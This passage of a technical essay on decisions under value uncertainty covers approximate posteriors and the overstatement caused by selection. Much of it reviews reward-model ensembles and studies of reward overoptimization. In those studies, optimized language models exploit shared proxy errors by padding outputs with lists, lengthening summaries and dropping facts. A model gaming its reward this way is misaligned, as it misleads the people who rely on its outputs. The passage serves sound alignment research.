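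Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this kind of overstatement a "selection tax" and prove that it grows on the order of √(ln K), where K is the number of actions. Squaring K only doubles the number of draws the agent needs, so lengthening the list of actions adds fairly little risk.

A search that adapts to the draws is more dangerous, because K must count every action at which the search could have ended, including those it never evaluated. Suppose a plan consists of 1,000 choices between two options. Under the posterior, each choice is equally likely to add 1 to utility or subtract 1, independently of the other choices. Every plan then has a mean utility of 0 and a standard deviation σ of about 32. The agent draws 100 hypotheses, goes through the choices one at a time, and keeps whichever option scores better on those draws. After 1,000 comparisons,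 it expects a utility of about 80, or 2.5σ. If it had scored 1,000 plans from a list fixed in advance, the overstatement would have averaged at most 0.37σ. Because the adaptive search could have ended at any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plans, its limit is 3.7σ.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a more general limit, σ√(2I/M), which covers adaptive searches. I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, which measures how much the sampling errors influence which action is chosen. It is zero if the agent chooses without looking at the draws, and never more than ln K. It is also small if one action is clearly best. When they simulated 1,000 options, one of them better than the rest, the overstatement shrank as that option's advantage grew.

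All these limits are multiples of σ, which can be very large for an action that is usually good but occasionally disastrous. A sample of 100 draws has about a 90% chance of missing a hypothesis whose probability is 0.001. If an action is worth −10,000 under that hypothesis and 1 under all the others, its mean utility is about −9, but an agent whose sample missed the hypothesis will estimate it as 1. If the agent reuses the draws, every other action that is terrible only under that hypothesis will look good too. An ensemble of five reward models is at best like a sample of five draws, which has a 59% chance of missing a hypothesis whose probability is 0.1.

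### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior p with the closest distribution q from some simpler family. It usually measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(u) ln(q(u)/p(u))

The sum weights each hypothesis by q(u), so a hypothesis to which q gives no probability adds nothing. If q drops hypotheses with a total posterior probability of π and rescales the rest, the divergence is only −ln(1 − π), which is close to π when π is small. q tends to drop hypotheses when the posterior has several separate peaks, or modes, and every distribution in the family has just one.

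In the ten-hypothesis example, dropping the tenth hypothesis gives a divergence KL(q‖p) of 0.105. Suppose action A is worth −1,000 under that hypothesis instead of −50. Its mean utility is then −91, so the agent should take B, which is worth 3. After dropping the hypothesis, the agent values A at 10 and takes it. The divergence would still be 0.105 if A were worth minus a billion under the dropped hypothesis, because the formula doesn't include utilities. In the other direction, KL(p‖q) is infinite, because q gives zero probability to a hypothesis that has positive probability under p.

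Variational inference also tends to understate uncertainty. The common mean-field version treats all the unknown quantities as independent. If the posterior is normal and two quantities each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, the mean-field fit gives each a standard deviation of about 0.44. Suppose an action has a utility of −1,000 if the first quantity is above 2, and 10 otherwise. The true probability that the quantity is above 2 is 2.3%, so the action's mean utility is about −13. The approximation puts the probability at about two in a million and the mean utility at almost 10. It still gets the mean utility right for actions whose utility is a linear function of the two quantities, because it gets their means right. The error would lead an optimizer to choose actions that have high utility except in the tails.

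Reversing the KL divergence doesn't always help. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) gives the example of a nuclear power plant operator who must decide whether to shut the plant down. The posterior for the plant's temperature has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the point of meltdown. The normal distribution that minimizes KL(q‖p) leaves out the small peak. The one that minimizes KL(p‖q) matches the posterior's mean and variance but still understates the chance of a meltdown enough that the operator makes the wrong decision.

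### Gaussian fits around one hypothesis

A method that needs less computation keeps only the most probable hypothesis. Suppose every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and an action has succeeded in all n of its trials. The most probable failure rate is zero however small n is, but the mean rate is 1/(n + 2), which is a third after one trial and 0.1% after a thousand. Using only the most probable rate makes an action tried once and an action tried a thousand times both look perfectly safe, so an optimizer may well choose one that it has hardly tried.

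The Laplace approximation is a normal distribution centered on the most probable hypothesis, with a width set by the posterior's curvature there. It therefore misses other modes and often misjudges the tails. For example, if the posterior is a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the approximation has half the correct standard deviation. It gives a 0.0002% probability of a value above 4, while the correct probability is 1.4%.

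*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares approximate inference methods for a robot that infers a person's utility function from their choices. In 1,000 simulations, the robot could do nothing, act at once or defer to the person. When it used a single fitted utility function, deferring never came out as best, because a robot that is certain of the person's utilities has nothing to learn from them. The Laplace approximation and two more accurate methods led to fairly similar decisions. But the robot had only three options, so the simulations don't show what would happen if it searched over many.

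### Networks that predict mean utility

An agent can also train a neural network to predict each action's mean utility directly, and then search for actions with high predictions. Suppose an action consists of 10,000 numbers and true utility is flat nearby, but the network wrongly predicts a slope of 0.01, up or down, for each number. If we change every number by 0.1 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the prediction typically moves by about 0.1. If we instead choose each direction to raise the prediction, as gradient ascent does, the errors add up and the prediction rises by 10. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of methods that search for good designs using a fixed dataset, describes such designs as adversarial. One remedy it covers is to train the network to predict lower values for them.

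Ma and Zhao tested selection by such predictions in three tasks where they knew every candidate's true value. Two tasks were to choose settings for a machine-learning method, and the third was to choose among 15,625 neural network designs. In one task, two linear models built the same way overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of randomly chosen candidates by more than the allowed margin. But when Ma and Zhao selected the candidate each model rated highest out of 1,000, the first model never overestimated it by that much, and the second always did.

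Random forests and nearest-neighbour models, which predict by averaging known examples, became safer as the number of candidates grew, although they overrated up to a third of random candidates. The effect of wider search depended on whether a model's errors lay among the candidates it ranked highest. Ma and Zhao prove that a model's predictions can match the truth almost perfectly on average while its top pick is the worst candidate. When they trained a model only on the worse half of the candidates in one task, its pick had a predicted score of 0.43 and a true score of 0.34.

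### When a small divergence protects the agent

If utilities have an upper and a lower limit, a small enough KL divergence does limit the harm. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance δ between p and q satisfies

δ ≤ √(KL/2)

Total variation is symmetric, so this holds for either direction of the divergence. Combined with the 2δ bound on the agent's loss, it limits the loss to √(2 KL) times the range of the utilities, however many actions the agent searches. A divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to 20% of the range, and a limit of 0.1% requires a divergence of at most 0.0000005. When the divergence is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least the full range, so it guarantees nothing. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) note in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that the divergence in variational inference can easily range from 1 to nearly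 500.

Without limits on utility, even a small divergence guarantees little. Huggins and colleagues give pairs of single-peaked distributions with a divergence below 0.9 whose means differ by arbitrarily many posterior standard deviations. They also give an example where the divergence is below 0.12 but the posterior's variance is arbitrarily many times larger than the approximation's. In some models, a small divergence does limit these errors. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) proves this for the mean and variance of each prediction in Gaussian process regression, where both distributions are Gaussian.

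A better guide is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Huggins and colleagues show that if this distance is ε, and an action's utility changes by at most L for each unit of change in the unknown quantity, then the action's estimated mean utility is off by at most εL. An optimizer can still do harm by finding actions with a very large L, whose utility changes abruptly with small differences in what people value.

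An approximation that is closer to the posterior overall can also be worse for a particular decision. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) gives an example in which the posterior has two pairs of correlated quantities, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.35. An approximation that keeps only the stronger correlation has a divergence of 0.07 from the posterior, while one that keeps only the weaker has a divergence of 0.62. But if the decision depends on the weakly correlated pair, the closer approximation leads to an avoidable loss and the other gives exactly the right answer.

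Errors can also persist if the approximation determines what the agent learns. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) simulated an agent that chose repeatedly between two options with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, starting from a prior that favoured the worse one. The agent did worse than with the exact posterior both when its approximation was 4.5 times the right width and when it was 0.3 times the right width, which made it overconfident, so it mostly kept to the worse option. They proved that an approximation can stay close to the posterior forever and still make the agent lose a fixed amount per round, because the agent never tries the option it needs to learn about. If KL(q‖p) stays below some limit, even a large one, occasional random choices can reduce the average loss per round to zero in the long run, but this is little use if a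 single random choice could be catastrophic.

### Fitting the approximation to the decision

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues proposed loss-calibrated inference, which looks for the approximation that leads to the best decision rather than the one closest to the posterior. In the power plant example, any distribution under which shutting down the plant is the best choice would be good enough.

Finding such an approximation directly would require the correct posterior, so the method maximizes a lower bound instead. If all utilities are positive, then for any distribution q,

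ln Σ p(u) u(a) ≥ Σ q(u) ln(p(u) u(a)/q(u))

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the action's true mean utility. The method adjusts both q and a to maximize the right-hand side. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and q drops some hypotheses. The right-hand side is then at most the logarithm of the sum of probability times utility over the remaining hypotheses, whose probabilities are not rescaled. This is equivalent to giving the action zero utility under every dropped hypothesis. If q drops the tenth hypothesis, A can score at most 0.9, whereas ordinary variational inference would give it 1. The bound never exceeds an action's true value, but it may fall so far below the value of a better action that the agent still chooses badly.

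Early results for the loss-calibrated method were modest. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested it on 100 artificial classification datasets, with a score of 0 for the best possible decisions and 1 for the worst. When one kind of mistake carried 20 times the loss of the other, and the test data resembled the training data, the method scored 0.189, the same as the Laplace approximation. Expectation propagation, a standard method that doesn't use the losses, scored 0.003, so a more accurate general approximation helped far more here than calibration did.

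Calibration has done better in Bayesian optimization, which uses a posterior over an unknown function to decide which expensive experiment to run next. Standard variational fits use much of their limited accuracy on regions with plenty of data but little promise, which can lead to a poor choice of experiment. In *Approximation-Aware Bayesian Optimization*, Maus, Kim and colleagues (2024) fitted the approximation and chose the experiment together. On eight tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft and designing molecules, their method almost always beat the standard fit and often needed only a small fraction of the experiments to match its results, though it takes more computation. Each experiment also reveals the true value of the chosen point, which corrects the model before the next choice, but an agent that makes one irreversible decision gets no such correction.

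### Checking the chosen action

The agent can remove the overstatement caused by sampling if it evaluates its chosen action again with fresh draws. The choice doesn't depend on the new draws, so the new estimate is unbiased. For the plan with 1,000 choices, 100 fresh draws would replace the estimate of 80 with one that has a mean of 0 and a standard error of about 3.

The agent can find a better action by spending more computation on the leading candidates. Suppose it screens a million actions with 100 draws each, then compares the top ten using 10,000 fresh draws each. The largest possible average overstatement falls from 0.53σ to 0.02σ, while the number of utility calculations rises by only 0.1%. The second stage can't recover a good action that the first stage ranked too low. And if the agent keeps searching until some action scores well in the second stage, it again selects for lucky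 draws.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests what happens when the same data is used both to choose who should receive a treatment and to estimate the benefit. The estimate was 6.9% too high on one dataset and 23.6% too high on another, but two other datasets showed no overestimate.

Fresh draws don't help if they come from the same faulty approximation. If q assigns zero probability to a hypothesis, no number of draws from q will recover it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found a similar problem in a simulation of assigning refugees to cities. They designed the simulation so that no policy could raise employment above the level under random assignment, but standard evaluations with a predictive model still showed gains of about 60%. They also prove that training a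 second model on separate data, and using it only for evaluation, may not remove the false gains, because both models can be biased in the same way.

Importance sampling can correct some of these errors by weighting each draw by p(u)/q(u), so that hypotheses to which q gives too little probability count for more. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it to correct a variational posterior when estimating the risks of decisions. But the agent can only reweight hypotheses it has drawn. In the mean-field example, it would need about 450,000 draws, on average, to get one where the first quantity is above 2.

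Ma and Zhao recommend checking a model's choices against true evaluations, which in their tasks meant training the chosen machine-learning system. For an agent with the right prior and likelihood, a slow but accurate calculation of mean utility would serve as the true evaluation. They take the candidate the model scores highest in each of many sets and check only those picks. If about 300 picks all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such picks are bad. With sets of 100 candidates, we would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen candidates to get the same assurance. In the task with 15,625 network designs, a model that had passed such an audit found designs in the top 1% with 25 times fewer true evaluations than random search, not counting the evaluations used for training and auditing.

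The result applies only to the model and the amount of search that the audit covered, so the agent needs a new audit if it retrains the model or searches more widely.

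## Does averaging reward models prevent overoptimization in practice?

Averaging several reward models reduces overoptimization but doesn't prevent it. In most experiments since 2023, the average of about five models has led to better outputs than a single model and let developers optimize harder before quality began to fall. But averaging didn't help where all the models overrated the same outputs.

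### An ensemble as a set of value hypotheses

To get training data for a reward model, developers ask people which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A neural network then learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Here r is the score, and the formula is the likelihood. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time.

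An ensemble is a group of reward models for the same task. If we treat each model as a hypothesis about values, the average of their scores is the expected utility when every hypothesis is equally likely.

An ensemble of reward models only loosely resembles a set of draws from a posterior. The spread of posterior draws reflects the uncertainty left by the data, while ensemble members often differ only because their training started from different random numbers or used the data in a different order. If we fit a straight line to ten points by least squares, every run gives the same line, so an ensemble of a thousand runs would show no uncertainty, even though ten points leave the slope uncertain. Neural networks do end up with different scores, but nothing in their training makes the spread of those scores match that of a posterior.

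The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same human choices, use the same formula and start from the same pretrained language model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists some designs that share even more, using a single network with several final layers to save compute. If no member comes close to people's true values, the ensemble in effect gives those values a probability of zero.

Gleave and Irving (*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, 2022) tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members predicts its errors. They made copies of a 417-million-parameter language model, gave each a new random final layer, and trained each on a random half of a set of human choices between summaries. Averaging the copies gave well-calibrated probabilities for which summary people would prefer.

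The disagreement among the ensemble's members was much less reliable. To measure errors exactly, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human choices, treated its predictions as the truth, and used them to label the data for new ensembles. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. Asking people about the pairs on which the members disagreed most also improved the ensemble no more than asking about random pairs. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a later comparison of methods, found that the reward model's size and the network it starts from matter most, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices.

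### The gold-model test

Nobody can ask people to rate every output of a long optimization run. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore introduced a test in which a large "gold" reward model plays the part of the true values:

1. A language model writes pairs of responses, and the gold model picks the better one in each pair.
2. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learn from these choices.
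3. Researchers optimize the language model's outputs against the proxies.
4. The gold model scores the results.

Overoptimization shows up as a gold score that rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

Researchers optimize in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. This moves the distribution of outputs away from the original by a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for 64 responses and 8.4 for 12,500. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the language model so that it produces higher-scoring responses. It can move the model much further, unless a KL penalty limits the change.

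### The mean and two cautious rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this test to compare three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k from an ensemble of k models:

- Mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Worst case: the lowest of the Rᵢ
- Variance penalty: R̄ − λ (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

The weight λ sets how much disagreement counts against a response. Suppose four of five reward models give one response 0 and the fifth gives it 10, while all five give another response 1. Averaging selects the first response, because its mean is 2 and the other's is 1. The worst-case rule selects the second, because the first response's lowest score is 0. The variance penalty also selects the second if λ is above 1/16, because the first response's scores have a variance of 16.

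In the main experiments, the gold model had 7 billion parameters, and each of the five proxies had 44 million. The proxies learned from the gold model's choices on 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues also made a version of the data with 25% of the choices reversed, to approximate how often human raters disagree.

With best-of-N sampling and correct labels, none of the three rules (the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty) overoptimized, even when choosing among 12,500 responses. They raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single models. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%, but the mean overoptimized while the other two rules did not. Even so, the mean's final responses beat those of single models 57.8% of the time, nearly as often as those of the worst case (58.3%) and the variance penalty (58.2%).

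Reinforcement learning produced larger differences. With noisy labels and proxies of 7 million parameters, a language model trained on the mean beat one trained on a single proxy 50.8% of the time, hardly better than chance. Models trained on the worst case won 57.9% of the time, and those trained with the variance penalty won 59.0%. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, models trained on the mean won 56.2% of the time, and those trained with the variance penalty won 63.1%.

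Even with the cautious rules, reinforcement learning overoptimized somewhat until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single proxy, they needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, which noticeably lowered performance.

Training on the mean went wrong by pushing the language model towards responses that some proxies rated much higher than others. With noisy labels, the variance among the proxies grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only by about 20% during training with the variance penalty.

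### Ensembles trained on human choices

A second experiment was less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used choices made by people instead of a gold model. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. For each task, they trained five reward models from each language model, which gave them 25 reward models per size.

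All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on outputs selected to score well under one of them. When a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries, its score for that summary was 2.2 points higher than for an average one. The gain was 2.0 points when measured by other reward models built from the same pretrained model, and 1.7 when measured by those built from different ones. So reward models built from the same pretrained model share some errors that averaging their scores can't remove.

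Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change its Bradley–Terry predictions. It also doesn't change how the ensemble's mean score ranks the responses, because every response to the prompt moves by the same amount. But the lowest of the five scores may come from the model with the lowest constant. They fixed this by training the models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

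The table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the unoptimized language model, according to a larger reward model trained on the same kind of data. Each response was chosen from 64 candidates for summaries or 32 for dialogue.

| Scoring rule | Summaries, 220M reward models | Summaries, 3B reward models | Dialogue, 3B reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
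| Mean, shared pretraining | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean, separate pretraining | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Worst case, separate pretraining | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Pretraining the reward models separately helped more than using cautious rules to combine their scores. Those rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest reward models on the summarization task.

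Every kind of ensemble could overoptimize under reinforcement learning. The next table shows the average score the larger reward model gave to dialogue responses when the ensemble's members had 220 million parameters. A lower KL weight allows more optimization.

| Scoring rule | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean, shared pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
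| Mean, separate pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

At a weight of 0.05, the single model was already getting worse, while the mean of separately pretrained models was still improving. At 0.025, that mean had also declined, and the cautious rule had declined further. When each member had 3 billion parameters, the mean of separately pretrained models kept improving down to a weight of 0.01, the lowest tested.

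These scores may be too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same data as the ensembles and could make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a different language model, which hadn't been trained on that data, to compare responses. Its comparisons showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning.

About half of the optimized models' dialogue responses contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human data. Summaries of forum posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became short and dropped the numbers. Optimizing against any single reward model had similar effects, so averaging the reward models couldn't prevent them.

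The reward models in the ensemble disagreed too little to reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimated it far from their training data. Optimization moves outputs away from the borderline cases and into regions far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

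### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty from a single expression. Let P be the distribution of possible scores for a response. Imagine an adversary who replaces P with a worse distribution Q, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The adversary's best choice gives the response a value of

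R̃ = min over Q of {E_Q[R] + β KL(Q‖P)} = −β ln E_P[exp(−R/β)]

To reach this minimum, the adversary multiplies the probability of each score R by exp(−R/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards low scores. If β is very large, any change costs too much, so Q stays equal to P and R̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, so the adversary puts everything on the lowest score and R̃ is the worst case. In between, R̃ is approximately

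R̄ − variance/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

In the ten-hypothesis example, the utility of action A is either 10 or −50, so it is far from normally distributed. Its mean is 4 and its variance is 324, and the agent prefers A to B only when A's value is above 3.

| β | Exact value of A | Value of A with the variance penalty |
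|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 2.38 |
| 10 | −27.2 | −12.2 |
| 1 | −47.7 | −158 |

With β at 1, the variance penalty puts A's value far below −50, the worst possible outcome. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because five members are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even their estimate of the variance has a typical relative error of about 71%.

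They suggest setting β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning so that developers have one fewer number to choose, though they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes. The KL weight limits how far the language model moves, and β limits how pessimistic the scores are.

The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign, β ln E_P[exp(R/β)], from a Bayesian account of reinforcement learning. The formula favors uncertain options, raising A's value to 5.4 when β is 100. An agent that maximizes mean utility would average the scores themselves, but this formula averages their exponentials, which gives extra weight to high scores. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so they clarify what each rule assumes but don't show which works best.

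### Shared and judge-specific errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why averaging leaves some errors in place. They call anything that scores responses a judge, whether it is a reward model or a language model with instructions to grade. In their simplest model, judge j gives a response the score

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and uⱼ is an error specific to judge j. Suppose these errors are independent of each other and average zero. The mean of J judges then has an error variance of

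Var(c) + Var(u)/J

More judges shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. If every judge's total error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the mean's error variance is σ² divided by

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of judges, meaning how many independent judges would give an equally accurate mean.

| Judges | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
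|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

However many judges we add, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million would be worth less than two. Reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 does more for ten judges than adding any number of similar ones. That fits the advantage of separate pretraining in *Helping or Herding?*

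Disagreement among the judges measures only their independent errors, u. The expected variance of their scores around the mean is Var(u)(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on their shared error, c. The mean can therefore be very inaccurate even when the judges mostly agree, and it can be accurate when they disagree widely, if their errors are large but independent.

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge gives one response 8 and another 6. The true qualities may be 8 and 6, or they may be 5 and 9, with every judge overrating the first response by 3 and underrating the second by 3. More generally, adding any function of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside information, such as human ratings or a way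 to check answers, or further assumptions about the errors. A better formula for combining the scores or a larger panel of judges is not enough.

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system in current use that is vulnerable to this problem. The system orders lists of items for users, scoring each ordering by the ensemble mean minus 0.01 standard deviations. Its reward models learn from different parts of the data to make their errors less alike, but the paper notes that any bias they all share remains uncorrected.

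### How many independent judges are there?

Afrin and Shihab also measured a panel of four real reward models from three model families, using a fifth from another family as the standard of quality. The four amounted to about 1.5 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab cite a similar result by Guneet Kohli, in which the votes of nine leading language models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

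The panel then picked the response it scored highest out of 32 from each of two small language models. It overstated the quality of its choice by 33% less than a single judge did for one language model and 46% less for the other. The choices themselves improved less, with the quality lost by not picking the best of the 32 falling by only 10% and 16%.

The figure of 1.5 depends on the fifth reward model, which serves as the standard. Any random errors of its own look like an error shared by the other four, which makes the panel seem less independent than it is. Any biases it has in common with the other four don't show up, which has the opposite effect. When Afrin and Shihab compared two possible standards from different families, the standards' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Changing the standard could therefore lead to quite different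 conclusions about open-ended prompts.

School maths problems avoid this difficulty, because a program can check the answers. For each of 120 test problems, five reward models scored 32 answers from a small language model. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 12 of those 44. Choosing by the worst-case score gave 13, as did a rule that penalizes disagreement between the models, and using the single model that had looked best beforehand gave 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear. On average, the five models together did about 3 percentage points better than one alone. The language model solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so there were few correct answers to find.

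Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that uses outside checks to limit how much a search can exploit the judges' errors. It was too loose to be informative with the 80 pairs of answers they had. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Does caution help?

Caution has had mixed results in experiments so far. It clearly helped in the noisy gold-model test, but usually made little difference or did harm when people supplied the choices and the ensemble members were pretrained separately.

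In *Pessimism's Paradox*, stronger penalties for departing from the original model went with more overoptimization later. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on preference data, using three strengths of this penalty. They then optimized each version against the mean of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on maths problems. They measured overoptimization by adding up, over the whole run, how far the reward outpaced accuracy relative to their starting values. The total was 31 with the weakest penalty, 43 with the middle one and 146 with the strongest.

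Sahoo and colleagues built caution into how they trained the language model rather than how they combined the scores, so their result doesn't count against using the worst-case score or the variance penalty. It is also weak evidence for a paradox, because three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six. The versions with a stronger penalty in the first stage also had a stronger one in the second, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They attribute the damage to a stronger penalty making the model's outputs less varied, but their algebra implies the opposite, and they measured almost no difference in variety.

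Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had more success with a penalty that doesn't depend on disagreement. They used one reward model and trained a second network to predict its internal activity on ordinary responses. The second network's predictions are worse for responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. They trained this network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but also tested the penalty on two other sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

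| Test | Reward alone, at the best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the reward alone, choosing among 512 responses gave worse results than choosing among fewer in all three tests. Adding a penalty on unusual responses removed this loss on GSM8K and reduced it in the other two tests. But in those two, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the most ordinary response. The penalty can catch an error that every member of an ensemble would make, if the error occurs on unusual responses. It would also reject a response that is unusual because it is exceptionally good.

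Another approach is to get the missing information from people. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a judge that is right about typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones. Suppose a language model produces bad outputs 1% of the time, and the judge scores them 1 point higher than good ones. In their model, optimization multiplies each output's probability by exp(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 10, the share of bad outputs rises from 1% to 99.6%.

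Labels from experts can correct the judge, but only if the experts see the bad outputs. Suppose there are 1,000 bad outputs, and each label corrects the judge's score for only one output. By a theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues, even 186,000 labels on the original model's outputs would, with 95% probability, leave the optimized model producing bad outputs at least 73% of the time. If the experts instead rated the kinds of outputs that optimization might favour, about 20,000 labels would be enough to find all the bad outputs with the same probability. In the researchers' experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, labelling these kinds of outputs reduced overoptimization, but labelling the original model's outputs did not.

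### What the experiments can show about the theorem

None of these ensembles is a correct posterior, so their failures don't contradict the proof that maximizing mean utility is optimal under one. Their successes don't confirm it either, because averaging would help by partly canceling independent errors even if the ensemble didn't approximate a posterior.

With a correct posterior and exact averages, a penalty for disagreement among the reward models couldn't raise expected true utility, because it could only lead the agent away from the action with the highest mean. But in the noisy gold-model test, the penalty did raise the gold score. In the example where one reward model gives 10 and four give 0, a mean of 2 is right only if there is a one in five chance that the response is worth 10. If such high scores are nearly always mistakes, the mean is too high.

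This may be partly because the ensembles are small. Even five draws from the correct posterior would give only a rough estimate of each response's mean utility, and the estimate would be roughest where the draws differ most. Discounting the roughest estimates then works like shrinking noisy measurements. Caution can therefore improve the results even if it is not a better goal than mean utility.

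Another difference is that the theorem averages over all the values that might be true, weighted by the prior, while each gold-model test uses only one gold model. To test the theorem directly, researchers would have to draw many gold models from a known distribution, give the agent that distribution and the correct likelihood, and average the results. If the agent's calculations were exact, the result would follow from the proof.

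These experiments do not test the other objection to averaging, that the action with the highest expected value may be a catastrophe. They report average scores and win rates over many prompts, and both can look good despite rare, large losses. For example, a system that gains 1 point on 99 of 100 prompts and loses 50 on the other one has an average gain of 0.49 points and a win rate of 99%.

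## Can uncertainty about values correct a wrong model of the world?

It can't. Averaging over value hypotheses helps an agent that is unsure how good an outcome would be, but the agent first has to predict the outcome. Suppose it predicts a single outcome f(a) for each action a. The mean utility is then

Û(a) = Σ P(u | evidence) u(f(a))

If the action leads to g(a) rather than the predicted outcome f(a), the agent evaluates the wrong outcome under every hypothesis in the sum. Even an agent certain of the true utility function u* would calculate u*(f(a)) instead of u*(g(a)). *On Training in Imagination* (2026) splits the error in an agent's expected reward into one term for its model of how the world changes and another for its model of reward. Learning more about values reduces only the error from the reward model.

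### A dam that floods the valley

An agent has to choose a dam design for a valley. It assigns 90% probability to residents caring mostly about low electricity bills and 10% to their caring mostly about the landscape. Its world model predicts that no design will cause a flood. But the rock is weak, and a concrete wall will give way.

| Outcome | Utility if residents want low bills | Utility if they want a fine landscape | Mean utility |
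|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete wall, no flood | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Wall with stone facing and trees, no flood | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Earth embankment, no flood | 6 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Flood | −100 | −100 | −100 |

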